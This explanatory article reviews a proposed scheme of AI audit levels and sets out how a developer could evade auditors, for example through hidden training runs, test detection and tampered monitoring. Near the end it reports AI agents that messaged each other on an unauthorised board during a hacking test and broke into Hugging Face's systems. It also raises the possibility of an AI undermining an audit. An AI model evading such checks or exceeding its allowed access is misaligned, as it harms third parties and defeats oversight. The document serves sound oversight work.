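# AI audit levels designed to hold even if the developer hides evidence

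## What changes when an auditor assumes the company may be lying

In an audit, a qualified person systematically checks an organisation's records, technology and claims, then tells others how far they can rely on them. Accountants have audited company finances in roughly the modern way since the nineteenth century, but auditing AI is new. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest design. It proposes that independent auditors examine the safety and security of every "frontier" company, meaning one whose general-purpose AI systems are no more than a year behind the best in the world.

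The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. Each level is a grade of confidence in an audit's conclusion, based on how much the auditor checked and how much they took on trust. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, the auditor trusts the company not to cheat. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are for readers who don't trust the company, so the audit's conclusions should hold up even if the company, or people inside it, try to mislead the auditor.

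Miles Brundage, the lead author, worked at OpenAI before cofounding the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US non-profit that campaigns for outside auditing of AI companies. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that its donors include the AI Underwriting Company and several non-executive employees and alumni of frontier AI companies, and that no donor supplies a majority of the money. AVERI plans pilot audits but does not aim to become a large auditor.

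### Terms

The auditor is an independent third party with no direct financial stake in the company. An internal audit department does not qualify, even if it is separate from the product teams. The auditor verifies the company's claims and also checks its conduct against the law, industry practice and the company's own published policies. This second check matters because a company that makes few claims leaves the auditor little to verify.

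Much of what a company tells an auditor consists of representations, which are formal statements by staff that something is true, such as "We trained this model only on the data listed here." The auditor can either accept a representation or test it, and the four levels differ largely in how often the auditor tests.

An AI model consists mostly of weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds. The developer sets the weights by repeatedly feeding data through the model on specialised chips and adjusting the numbers, a process called a training run. Compute is the computing power this uses, which grows with the number of chips, their speed and the hours they run. Using a finished model also takes compute.

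An auditor with black-box access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs, much as a customer does. Gray-box access adds some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or the reasoning text it generates before an answer. White-box access includes all the internals, including the weights. Brundage and colleagues also count "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, logs and internal documents. When they surveyed the field at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access.

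At AAL-1, or limited assurance, a small team typically spends a few weeks on one system and largely accepts the company's claims. At AAL-2, or moderate assurance, auditors work for months with gray-box access, interview staff and base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. They still assume that the areas they sampled resemble those they didn't and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

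### Error and deception

Financial auditors have written the most detailed rules about deception, meaning intentional misstatement or concealment. For companies listed in the United States, the main text is *AS 2401*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US set up to oversee auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. AS 2401 distinguishes fraud from error primarily by intent, and it treats deliberate omissions as fraud as well as false entries. An auditor can't tell from a wrong figure alone whether a clerk mistyped it or a manager ordered it.

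Intent matters to the auditor because honest mistakes do not change in response to the audit. Suppose that 5 per cent of a developer's 1,000 safety-test records contain careless mistakes. An auditor who draws 60 records at random has about a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one bad record, since the chance of missing them all is roughly 0.95 to the power of 60, or 4.6 per cent. Suppose instead that only one record is false, and that someone falsified it because that test would have delayed a product. The same draw has a 6 per cent chance of including it, and the auditor would still have to notice that it was false. If that person removed the record before handing over the set, the chance is zero, no matter how many records the auditor draws. The PCAOB likewise warns that procedures that work well against error may fail against fraud.

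AS 2401 describes several ways people hide fraud, including withholding evidence, giving misleading answers and falsifying documents, for instance by altering shipping papers or forging electronic approvals. Auditors rarely authenticate such documents, and the PCAOB does not expect them to be trained to do so. An AI developer could similarly backdate a sign-off on a release or edit a log of test results. Both records are ordinary computer files, which an administrator can change without leaving physical marks.

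Collusion also defeats the safeguard of checking one employee's account against another's. An auditor who doubts one employee's explanation will usually ask a second employee, and will doubt it less if the two accounts match. If the employees have agreed on a false story, the check leaves the auditor more confident in it. People outside the company can also collude, and the PCAOB gives the example of a false confirmation from a third party involved in the fraud.

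Unlike ordinary employees, managers can override the company's own controls. A control is any internal rule or mechanism meant to stop or reveal wrongdoing, such as a requirement that two people approve a payment. Executives can order staff to bypass a control or enlist their help in doing so, while it still appears to work from outside. Much of the evidence AI companies can offer an auditor concerns controls, such as a release checklist, a safety committee, or a rule about who may copy the model weights. Proof that the checklist exists and that staff normally follow it is only weak evidence that the chief executive didn't waive it for a particular release.

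Suspicious signs are often inconclusive too. A missing contract may mean fraud, or someone may have misfiled it. An employee who reports a fraud may be mistaken or have a grudge. Brundage and colleagues note that an AI company that cannot fully account for its compute may be trying to mislead the auditor or may have kept poor records.

People don't have to be villains to deceive an auditor. The PCAOB lists three conditions that are generally present when fraud occurs: an incentive or pressure, an opportunity, and a way for the people involved to justify the act to themselves. A manager may regard a misstatement as an aggressive reading of complicated rules, or as a temporary fix until results improve. Frontier AI companies face this kind of pressure because, as Brundage and colleagues argue, the firms that judge whether a model is too risky to release are also racing to release it. They cite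 the aircraft maker Boeing as an example. The US aviation regulator let certain Boeing employees certify parts of the 737 MAX on its behalf. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of those employees reported undue pressure from management, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

### What reasonable assurance promises

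Financial auditors promise "reasonable assurance" that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. A misstatement is material if it is large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts. Reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance, according to the PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources*, and it commits the auditor to look for fraud. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, from the SEC, the US securities regulator, is stricter in tone. It reminds auditors that their duty extends beyond AS 2401, because considering fraud is also part of many other auditing standards.

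The PCAOB acknowledges that this promise has limits. Auditors cannot give absolute assurance, and even one who does everything properly may miss a material fraud, because false evidence can look valid. Auditors also do not decide whether anyone broke the law. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets standards that apply outside the US system. Its *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) assigns the primary responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud to the company's management and those who oversee it, rather than to the auditor, though they are also the people best placed to commit a large fraud.

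Many people believe that a clean audit rules out fraud. Accountants call the difference between that belief and the auditor's actual task the expectations gap. After several large corporate failures, the IAASB (2025) revised ISA 240, its fraud standard, to clarify auditors' duties, require them to apply a "fraud lens" when assessing risk, and make their reports more open about fraud. The revised standard still requires only reasonable assurance.

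Brundage and colleagues place reasonable assurance at AAL-2, but the match is loose. The PCAOB tells auditors to assume neither that management is honest nor that it is dishonest, whereas an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. An AAL-2 auditor is therefore less suspicious than an ordinary auditor of a listed company's accounts is supposed to be. The placement makes more sense if it reflects what financial audits achieve in practice. Brundage and colleagues conclude that these audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, and that a new auditing regime can honestly either declare some kinds of deception out of scope or require unusually deep access, laborious testing and strong penalties for misrepresentation. AAL-1 and AAL-2 declare some kinds of deception out of scope.

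Financial auditors already have techniques for checking a company that may be lying. For a specific fraud risk, the PCAOB suggests visiting sites unannounced, counting cash by surprise, and questioning major customers orally as well as in writing. When observing an inventory count, auditors may open boxes or check whether goods are stacked in a hollow square to make the pile look larger. These techniques yield evidence that the company had no chance to prepare or that comes from someone else. Auditors of AI companies have a harder time finding outside evidence, because a sale leaves records with the customer and the bank, while a training run on the company's own chips may leave none outside the company.

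### Genuine logs and a missing run

An auditor who takes deception seriously has to ask about both correctness (whether what the auditor saw is true) and completeness (whether anything important was left out). Even if everything the auditor saw is true, the audit can reach a false conclusion if important evidence is missing.

Suppose a developer gives its auditor the logs of twelve training runs. The auditor finds no alterations in any log, the dates match the staff calendar, and the engineers describe the runs accurately. The auditor also has white-box access to all twelve resulting models, which behave safely. But the developer did not disclose a thirteenth run, in which it trained one of the twelve models further to remove its refusals of dangerous requests. Although every document is genuine, the auditor wrongly believes there were only twelve runs.

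More work on the twelve logs will never correct that belief, because the set is incomplete. Deeper access does not help either, since white-box access covers only models the auditor already knows about. The auditor needs evidence about the total number of runs, such as testimony from an employee who knows about the thirteenth, or a count of the company's chips and working hours that the known runs don't fully account for. Brundage and colleagues describe this "completeness problem" as one of three obstacles between present methods and the two highest audit levels.

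The problem is worse in AI than the example suggests, because what the company leaves out can be very small. Brundage and colleagues mention an engineer who disables one safety feature and a person who carries model weights out of a datacentre on a USB stick. Either act would take little compute or time but could change how dangerous the company's technology is.

Honest companies also fail to give auditors complete lists of their models. A frontier developer keeps many models at once, including saved versions from different stages of training, research models, previews for business partners, variants for single customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The manager who hands over the list may not know about some of them. Auditors also need a threshold for which models to include, since they can't examine every minor experiment. Accountants have long experience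 in setting materiality thresholds in money, but the AI field does not yet agree even on how large a change in a model's capabilities should reopen a finished audit. A company that wants to hide something will try to keep it just below whatever threshold the auditor sets.

### The Volkswagen test

A company can also build concealment into the product being tested. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation to Volkswagen over software in some of its diesel cars. According to the agency, the software used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect when a car was undergoing an official emissions test. The emissions controls ran in full during a test, but on the road the software reduced their effect, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, a harmful group of exhaust gases, at up to 40 times the permitted level.

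These cars had passed official laboratory tests. The first sign of trouble came in 2014, when researchers at West Virginia University published measurements they took with portable instruments while driving diesel cars on ordinary roads. The road figures were far above the laboratory ones. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them. According to the notice, it admitted to the software only when regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation.

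Volkswagen's cars gave accurate emissions readings in the laboratory but ran differently when customers drove them. Brundage and colleagues cite regulator-run emissions testing as one precedent for the secure test environment they want for AI, in which the company can neither watch nor influence the auditor's tests. The Volkswagen case shows that such an environment is not enough by itself, because the official test followed a fixed, published driving schedule that the car could recognise without anyone at Volkswagen watching.

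An AI developer could do something similar with less effort. Companies already route users to different models and adjust the filters around them, so a dishonest one could recognise the auditor's account and send its questions to a more cautious version. Among other safeguards, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors confirm that the model they tested is the one customers receive, for example by comparing statistical signatures of the two. They also propose testing under conditions that resemble real use, as the West Virginia researchers did when they took the cars out of the laboratory.

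### Who might be deceiving the auditor

At least five kinds of deceiver could mislead an auditor, and they control different evidence, so "the company" is too imprecise a term.

- The company's leadership can override controls, choose which staff the auditor meets and sign false representations. It can also arrange for several departments to tell the same story.
- One team might soften a test result to protect a launch date. The executives above it may then sign a representation in good faith that is false, so the sincerity of the person who signs proves little.
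- A single employee can steal weights or forge an approval. Here the company is a victim too and has its own reasons to help the auditor.
- An auditor can collude with the company, or can simply depend on it too much to press hard. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about 27 million dollars for consulting and 25 million for auditing, so that a hard line on the accounts put more than the audit fee at risk.
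- The AI system itself may one day plan to undermine an audit, a possibility for which Brundage and colleagues want auditors to prepare.

Evidence that works well against one kind of deceiver can be useless against another. A record of everyone who opened the files containing the model's weights will probably expose a lone thief. But if the company's leaders are behind the deception, they can decide what goes into the record and which copy the auditor receives.

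## What the two highest levels demand and what they still take on trust

To guard against dishonest leaders, an auditor needs to see the company's activity without relying on those leaders. AAL-3 auditors get broad and continuing access for this reason. AAL-4 auditors also check whether anyone has tampered with the means of access. Brundage and colleagues call their descriptions of the levels preliminary sketches. They consider AAL-3 at least very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible.

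An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a high assurance level doesn't mean that the company is safe. Brundage and colleagues mostly give examples of favourable findings, because they expect companies to fix many problems before the auditor publishes anything.

### Why the auditor examines the whole company

Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when a correct finding about one part of a company misleads readers about the rest. An auditor can examine a well-behaved flagship model and miss a riskier one elsewhere, or test a system whose filters and tools the company later changes. Parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together. A company may also protect its public product well but its model weights badly.

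These errors can be accidental, but a dishonest company can also cause them on purpose. If an audit covers only one model, the company can hide work elsewhere without lying about that model. The auditor therefore examines models and systems, computing hardware, and governance (who makes decisions and how) together, so that evidence about one can contradict a false account of another. For example, the chips may have been busy in a month when the company lists no training, or meeting minutes may mention a model missing from the company's list. Governance also helps the auditor judge how far to trust a document, by showing who wrote it and what the writer stood to gain.

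### AAL-3, or high assurance

At AAL-3 the lead auditor works with the company for several years, and many subcontractors contribute. Every company activity is in scope unless there is a reason to exclude it, and the auditor has authority to examine any system, process or decision.

On the technical side, the auditor has white-box access to all the company's models, along with the training data and detailed logs. The company also hands over its full safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe, and the auditor directly verifies every material part of them. The auditor also tracks how the company used its computing power. This compute accounting is supported by cryptographic records such as proof of training, which lets an outsider check that a model came from a declared training run.

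The auditor can also interview all relevant staff and read internal communications about safety and security as staff write them. They review major decisions, such as a training run, a release or an exception to a safety rule, while the company is making them. This lets them see, for example, an engineer's objection that the company might remove from its records before a later audit. But someone has to decide which staff and messages count as relevant, and executives who want to hide something can discuss it by phone.

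A company may also refuse a request. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count an unjustified refusal against the company, in line with financial auditing standards, and they want a fair process for arbitrating disputes. This rule gives the company a reason not to block the auditor openly, but it has no effect on systems that the auditor does not know to ask about.

Because a company can change after the auditor has checked it, automated monitoring continues throughout the engagement. It covers how the models behave, which systems the company has deployed and how it uses its chips. A certificate automatically lapses when something material changes. If the company replaces a safety filter, for instance, any conclusion that relied on the old filter is suspended until the auditor has reviewed the new one.

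With all this in place, Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to detect most concealment and corner-cutting, as well as material misrepresentations and significant safety gaps. They also expect auditors to find undisclosed major training runs if the compute accounting is good enough. In their example of an AAL-3 conclusion, the auditor has continuous visibility into all major training runs and deployments, and "compute accounting confirms no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold".

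The hidden thirteenth run described earlier could easily fall below the threshold in that sentence, because further training of a finished model can take far less compute than making the model did. The auditor could then truthfully issue the conclusion even though the altered model existed.

### What AAL-3 auditors assume

AAL-3 auditors assume that their monitoring works as intended and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues accept that an AAL-3 audit can miss extremely sophisticated deception, in which the company compromises the monitoring or several parties collude. It can also miss tampering with chips before they reach the company.

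The first assumption is fragile because the company owns the buildings and machines where much of the monitoring takes place. For example, if a program on each server reports to the auditor how hard the chips are working, an engineer with full control of the server might alter the program or feed it readings recorded on a quiet day. The auditor would then have a complete and continuous but false record, and monitoring for more years would only add more false readings.

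The assumption about auditors requires only one good auditor out of several. If a company hires three auditors who each check everything and each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that all three are corrupt is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent.

But the lead auditor can subcontract specialised parts of the work. If only one team checks the compute records, the chance that only a corrupt auditor is looking for hidden training is back to 10 per cent, even if the biosecurity specialists are honest. The assumption therefore has to hold for each important part of the audit. The chances may also not be independent, since auditors who rely on the same source of income, or on the same software from the company, can all fail for the same reason.

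Brundage and colleagues say that when the stakes are very high, AAL-3 would still not be enough for a very sceptical party, one who believes the company would use any opportunity to cut corners or deceive its auditors. Such a party expects the company to attack the things that AAL-3 auditors take for granted. Corrupting the monitoring or recruiting an auditor is harder than withholding a document, but a company with enough to gain may think it worthwhile.

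AAL-3 therefore suits readers who think the company may hide things but won't, or can't, subvert the audit itself. An insurer might accept that assumption, but a rival government probably wouldn't. AAL-4 is the only level that fully assumes the company is determined to cheat.

### Who pays the auditor

The independence rules also become stricter at AAL-3, which makes an honest auditor more likely. AAL-2 auditors must already avoid depending on one client, disclose their terms of engagement and observe a cooling-off period when people move between auditor and company. AAL-3 auditors must also disclose more about their finances, and someone other than the company must pay for the audit. An oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. Brundage and colleagues want governments to back such a body for AI, modelled on the PCAOB.

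Current practice is far from this. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California State Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan pointed out that independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest. She was behind two bills on AI auditors that California's governor signed in September 2026. One sets standards for the organisations that would employ evaluators, and the other creates a registry of evaluators.

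A company can influence its auditor even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. The auditor may expect future work, or continued access to the company's models, to depend on a favourable finding. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the AI policy researcher Keller Scholl gives the example of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if an agency's employee thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. Government certification didn't stop the agencies from giving ratings that didn't match the risks. Scholl argues that they had little reason to act differently, since refusing business would lose them market share at once, while any penalty would come years later and would never be large enough to threaten the firm.

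Scholl is criticising proposals for a market of licensed AI verifiers, but the example exposes a gap in AAL-3 too. The banks had power over the agencies because they both paid and chose them. AAL-3 removes the power that comes from paying, but Brundage and colleagues don't specify who chooses an AAL-3 auditor. If an insurer paid and the company still chose from a list of accredited auditors, the company could pick the most lenient. Brundage and colleagues recognise that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, and their sketch of AAL-4 includes "independently selected" audit teams.

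Brundage and colleagues list several parties that could pay for the audits, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors, and an industry-wide levy. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, because an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk and so wants an accurate audit. However, an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit, so it has less reason to pay for a search for dangers whose harm would go far beyond that limit. These are the dangers for which people would most want AAL-3 or AAL-4.

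The AI Underwriting Company, one of AVERI's donors, has proposed an underwriting standard for AI and might gain if insurers had a larger role. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AVERI had raised $7.5 million at launch and was aiming for $13 million. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a specific payment model and call for more research.

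There is little evidence on which model works best. Brundage and colleagues cite an experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat as one of the few exceptions. Instead of letting factories choose and pay their auditors, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of payment mattered by itself. A pollution reading is also much easier to repeat than an audit of a whole AI company.

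Rules on ownership and income are hard to apply in such a small field, because many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that need auditing. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit, but would let other team members hold it if they disclose it. They also suggest that recent employees could work as subcontractors with a narrow technical task.

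In other fields, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees typically counts as a threat to the firm's independence. A firm that audited only six frontier companies for equal fees would get about 17 per cent of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit for AI may have to be higher. Paying the auditor from another source would reduce this dependence, but a company could still make a critical auditor's work slow and unpleasant.

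### AAL-4, or very high assurance

An AAL-4 audit is continuous and has no set end. Several independently selected teams have full access to the organisation, including its training data, model weights and the settings of deployed systems. They can also visit physical sites and interview staff at short notice. Tamper-evident logs, which make later changes or deletions detectable, cover the whole infrastructure.

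Most of what AAL-4 adds addresses the assumptions AAL-3 auditors make. To check whether the monitoring works, auditors use attestation, in which a chip produces a signed report of the software it is running. They also destroy samples of the hardware to look for tampering. Other specialists try to fool the verification system itself. The software that tracks where models and data came from is open source, so outsiders can read it, and engineers have proved mathematically that it meets its specification, a process called formal verification.

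Several teams verify the company independently, with "no shared dependencies" such as common tools or information sources, to reduce reliance on any one auditor. Auditors also make regular unannounced inspections. Whistleblowers, who can expose fraud that every audit team has missed, can earn rewards for revealing theft or unaccounted computing power.

The sketch leaves some of the organisation unclear. Brundage and colleagues allow for "one or more" accredited lead auditors, with a range of subcontractors. If a single lead auditor coordinates all the teams and writes the final conclusion, every team depends on the same person or firm. Keeping the teams separate would probably require at least two lead auditors who report separately.

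Brundage and colleagues think governments would probably have to take part to give the audit legitimacy, enforce the rules and provide access to national security information. Some auditors might need security clearances. The audit might also need representatives from several jurisdictions, which would matter if one government had its own reasons to protect a company. The description of AAL-4 doesn't repeat the rule about outside payment, but the rule presumably still applies, since it would make little sense to relax it at the stricter level.

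At AAL-4, auditors should be able to detect deliberate deception, including relatively small hidden training runs, hidden uses of finished models, selective disclosure, and secret systems without safeguards. In the example conclusion, the auditor confirms that the company has complied with agreed restrictions on further training for dangerous capabilities, "even accounting for potential evasion attempts". To justify that, the auditor would need to be able to catch the thirteenth run, which an AAL-3 audit could miss.

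AAL-4 auditors promise to detect any violation of an assumption on which an important safety or security claim depends before the violation can cause significant harm. How quickly they must detect it depends on the violation. If a company secretly starts a training run that will last for weeks, auditors may have days to find it. If someone copies the model weights onto a USB stick and leaves the building, finding out the next day won't bring the weights back. In such cases the auditor can give very high assurance only if the company's security prevents the act or stops it within minutes.

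The phrase "very high assurance" has no settled meaning in auditing. Brundage and colleagues use it to connect auditing with arms control, where states need to verify that their rivals are keeping an agreement. They think the United States and China might need AAL-4 audits to cooperate on AI safety standards. They also think a single country might need them for its own regulation, if AI became so capable that the country could no longer tolerate much uncertainty about the risks.

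| | AAL-3, high assurance | AAL-4, very high assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Several years for the lead auditor | Continuous |
| Access | All models, including weights; training data; logs and compute records; any decision; all relevant staff and safety communications | Full access for several teams; tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; short-notice visits and interviews |
| Methods | Automated monitoring; study of the models' internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware attestation; destructive tests of chip samples; unannounced inspections; whistleblower rewards; attacks on the verification system |
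| Who audits | Several accredited auditors, under an oversight body | One or more lead auditors and several separate teams, probably with government involvement |
| Who pays | Someone other than the company | Not specified; presumably the same rule |
| What auditors can detect | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs and secret systems |
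| What they can miss | Compromised monitoring; collusion among several parties; tampering in the chip supply chain | Wholly new ways of evading checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
| What they assume | Monitoring works; at least one auditor is honest and competent | Designers of the checks know the relevant ways to cheat; established cryptography is sound |
| Example conclusion | No undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | The company kept to limits on dangerous further training, even allowing for attempts to evade the checks |

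### What AAL-4 auditors assume

Brundage and colleagues name two things that could still defeat an AAL-4 audit. One is an unknown flaw in a cryptographic algorithm that experts have long used and studied. A company that secretly knew how to break an algorithm behind the logs and signed reports could forge evidence that looked perfect. Trusting these algorithms seems the safer of the two assumptions, because many people outside AI have strong reasons to look for such flaws, and a company would have to find one that all of them had missed.

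The other is a new method of evasion that the designers of the checks didn't think of, even with ample resources. No one can list such methods in advance, and it is hard to estimate how likely they are. Having specialists attack the verification system can reduce the risk, but it has the same limits as penetration testing, in which companies pay experts to break into their computer systems. If the testers get in easily, the defences are weak, but even if they fail, a better-funded attacker might still succeed. An AAL-4 audit that has survived many attacks deserves more trust than one that nobody has attacked, but the tests can't prove that no attack would succeed.

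The list of limits omits some other things that AAL-4 auditors rely on. Brundage and colleagues describe the auditors as fully understanding the company's systems, hardware and governance. If the company secretly rents chips in a building the auditors don't know about, signed reports from the known chips will be accurate but incomplete. A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, but people still have to decide whether the specification covers everything that matters.

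AAL-4 also can't entirely avoid trusting auditors. A cryptographic proof can convince someone who distrusts the person presenting it, but a report of an interview or site visit can't be checked in the same way. Using separate audit teams makes it much harder for a company to corrupt all of them, but at least one team still has to be honest and competent.

The public has to trust more people than the auditors do because it won't see most of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose that the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report. Other employees and relevant government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version, while the public would get a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. The company could publish a summary with the auditor's attestation that it is fair. The assurance level reflects how much the auditor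 checked, but outside readers also depend on the auditor to insist that the summary omit nothing important.

### The top tiers of other schemes

Other graded schemes have demanding top tiers, but none of those compared here presumes that the organisation under review is hiding evidence.

The nearest comparison in computing is Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. At EAL7, the highest of its seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, the developer must give a formal, mathematical account of the product's design. Evaluators repeat the developer's tests and try to break into the product as a highly capable attacker would.

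That attacker is someone other than the developer, trying to defeat the finished product. The evaluators test the developer's claims and check the security of its development sites, but they evaluate a product that the developer has put forward. Unlike AAL-4 auditors, they don't have to search for systems the company hasn't mentioned. EAL7 also uses formal methods to help show that the product is sound, whereas AAL-4 uses them to help show that the tools for checking the company are sound.

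*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) considers how an outsider could check whether an AI company follows its own published safety framework. It suggests minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of such a review, which differ in matters such as who conducts it, which sources the reviewer uses and how much the company discloses afterwards. Even the comprehensive version isn't defined by an assumption that the company is trying to deceive the reviewer. A thorough reviewer may well uncover deception, but the checks aren't necessarily designed to work against a company that expects them and is trying to defeat them.

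European product rules come a little closer in one respect. Manufacturers can declare for themselves that many products meet the safety rules, but an accredited outside body has to review the design of high-risk products and test them. Public authorities also spot-check products already on the market and can order recalls or fines. A spot check can catch a manufacturer that sent the laboratory a better product than the one it sells, because the authorities can get the product without the manufacturer's help. That isn't possible with a model that an AI company uses only internally.

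## Auditors inside the company, whistleblowers and unannounced inspections

AAL-3 auditors learn about a company mainly by spending time inside it. An outsider who tests a model just before its release sees only the finished product, but the most serious problems may arise earlier. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, gives an example in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). In July 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, were taking a hacking test at OpenAI when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Apollo, the problem arose so early in development that tests of the finished model could not have caught it.

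An embedded auditor is an outside auditor who works inside the company with continuing access, and so may see such things as they happen.

### From a training decision to a lapsed certificate

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check each part of a company about as often as that part changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture in depth once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Automated monitoring would cover whatever can change within hours, such as a model's behaviour and settings.

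Suppose a developer's managers approve the training run for a new model. The auditor reads the proposal and records, before anyone knows the results, which safety tests the company has promised to run and which results would stop the release. During training, a saved copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint, fails a test, and a manager asks for an exception. The auditor sees the request, an engineer's objection, and the manager's reason for going ahead. At the release meeting, the auditor can compare what the company promised with what it did.

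The auditor then issues a conclusion and states the conditions it depends on. Brundage and colleagues suggest naming the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model, and defining in advance what counts as a material change. Some important changes look minor, such as loosening a filter slightly or sending some users to a different model at certain times of day. If the company later wants to let the model send emails, it should warn the auditor, because the change will suspend the conclusion. Similarly, an aviation organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its approval.

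A dishonest company won't warn the auditor about a change, so the auditor has to rely on monitoring to notice it. An expiry date on the certificate gives some protection if the monitoring fails. If certificates last 90 days, a hidden change made at a random moment stays under a valid certificate for 45 days on average. A company that knows the dates can make the change just after a renewal and keep a valid certificate for almost the full 90 days.

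The company can also split one large change into many small ones. Suppose the conclusion lapses if the share of dangerous requests that the model refuses falls by more than two percentage points between monthly checks. A company could lower the share by one point a month, from 99 to 89 per cent over ten months, without triggering a review. The auditor can prevent this by comparing each month's version with the one they originally certified. A very low trigger would also work, but Brundage and colleagues warn against overreacting to changes, and an auditor who gets hundreds of alerts a week will probably start to ignore them.

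### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants and banks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. These resident inspectors walk around the plant, watch maintenance and follow the operator's daily meetings. The NRC limits how long they may stay at one plant, to reduce the risk of capture, in which inspectors come to see things as the operator does.

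Resident inspectors did not prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity about the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the cooling water. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have found the corrosion, and that its inspections had produced inaccurate and incomplete information. The inspectors had the right to look anywhere, but this did not help where they relied on the operator's description. The operator had also misled the NRC while arguing to postpone a shutdown for inspection. In 2006 it admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements, and agreed to pay $28 million.

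Supervisors also keep examiners inside the largest US banks. Dozens of them were assigned to JPMorgan Chase in early 2012, when traders in London took positions that eventually cost the bank more than 6 billion dollars. Senate investigators reported in 2013 that the bank had left the trading unit's figures out of regular reports to its supervisor, and that examiners had not noticed. The examiners began pressing the bank after newspapers wrote about the trades. This was a completeness failure like the missing thirteenth run, even though the examiners were already inside the bank.

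A few years earlier, after the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia University, why its supervision had missed so much. In 2009 he described examiners who deferred to the banks and avoided confrontation. One person he interviewed had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

Examiners do seem to make a difference, however. In 1983, an office that supervised savings banks moved from Little Rock to Dallas and lost many of its staff. The economists John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that its banks then took more risks than comparable ones elsewhere, and more of them failed. The study measured the effect of losing supervision in general, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from having examiners on site.

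The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that people who evaluate AI companies already say they have to be careful because they want the companies to let them back in. The NRC can rotate its inspectors among dozens of plants, but AI auditors could rotate among only a handful of frontier companies.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

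METR's August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, drew on the company's records. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. An outsider testing the released model would not have learned any of this.

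Three people working eight hours a day for six days would have about seven seconds to read each of 70,000 messages, so the investigators handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They described these agents as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, and that good methods for understanding groups of AI agents did not yet exist.

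The team could examine OpenAI's records, but six days was too short to establish that they were complete. Hugging Face provided an outside check because it was the victim and had noticed the attack itself. A secret training run on a company's own chips has no victim with its own logs. The investigation also covered only one known incident. In November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If he is right, the outsiders examined a small part of the problem.

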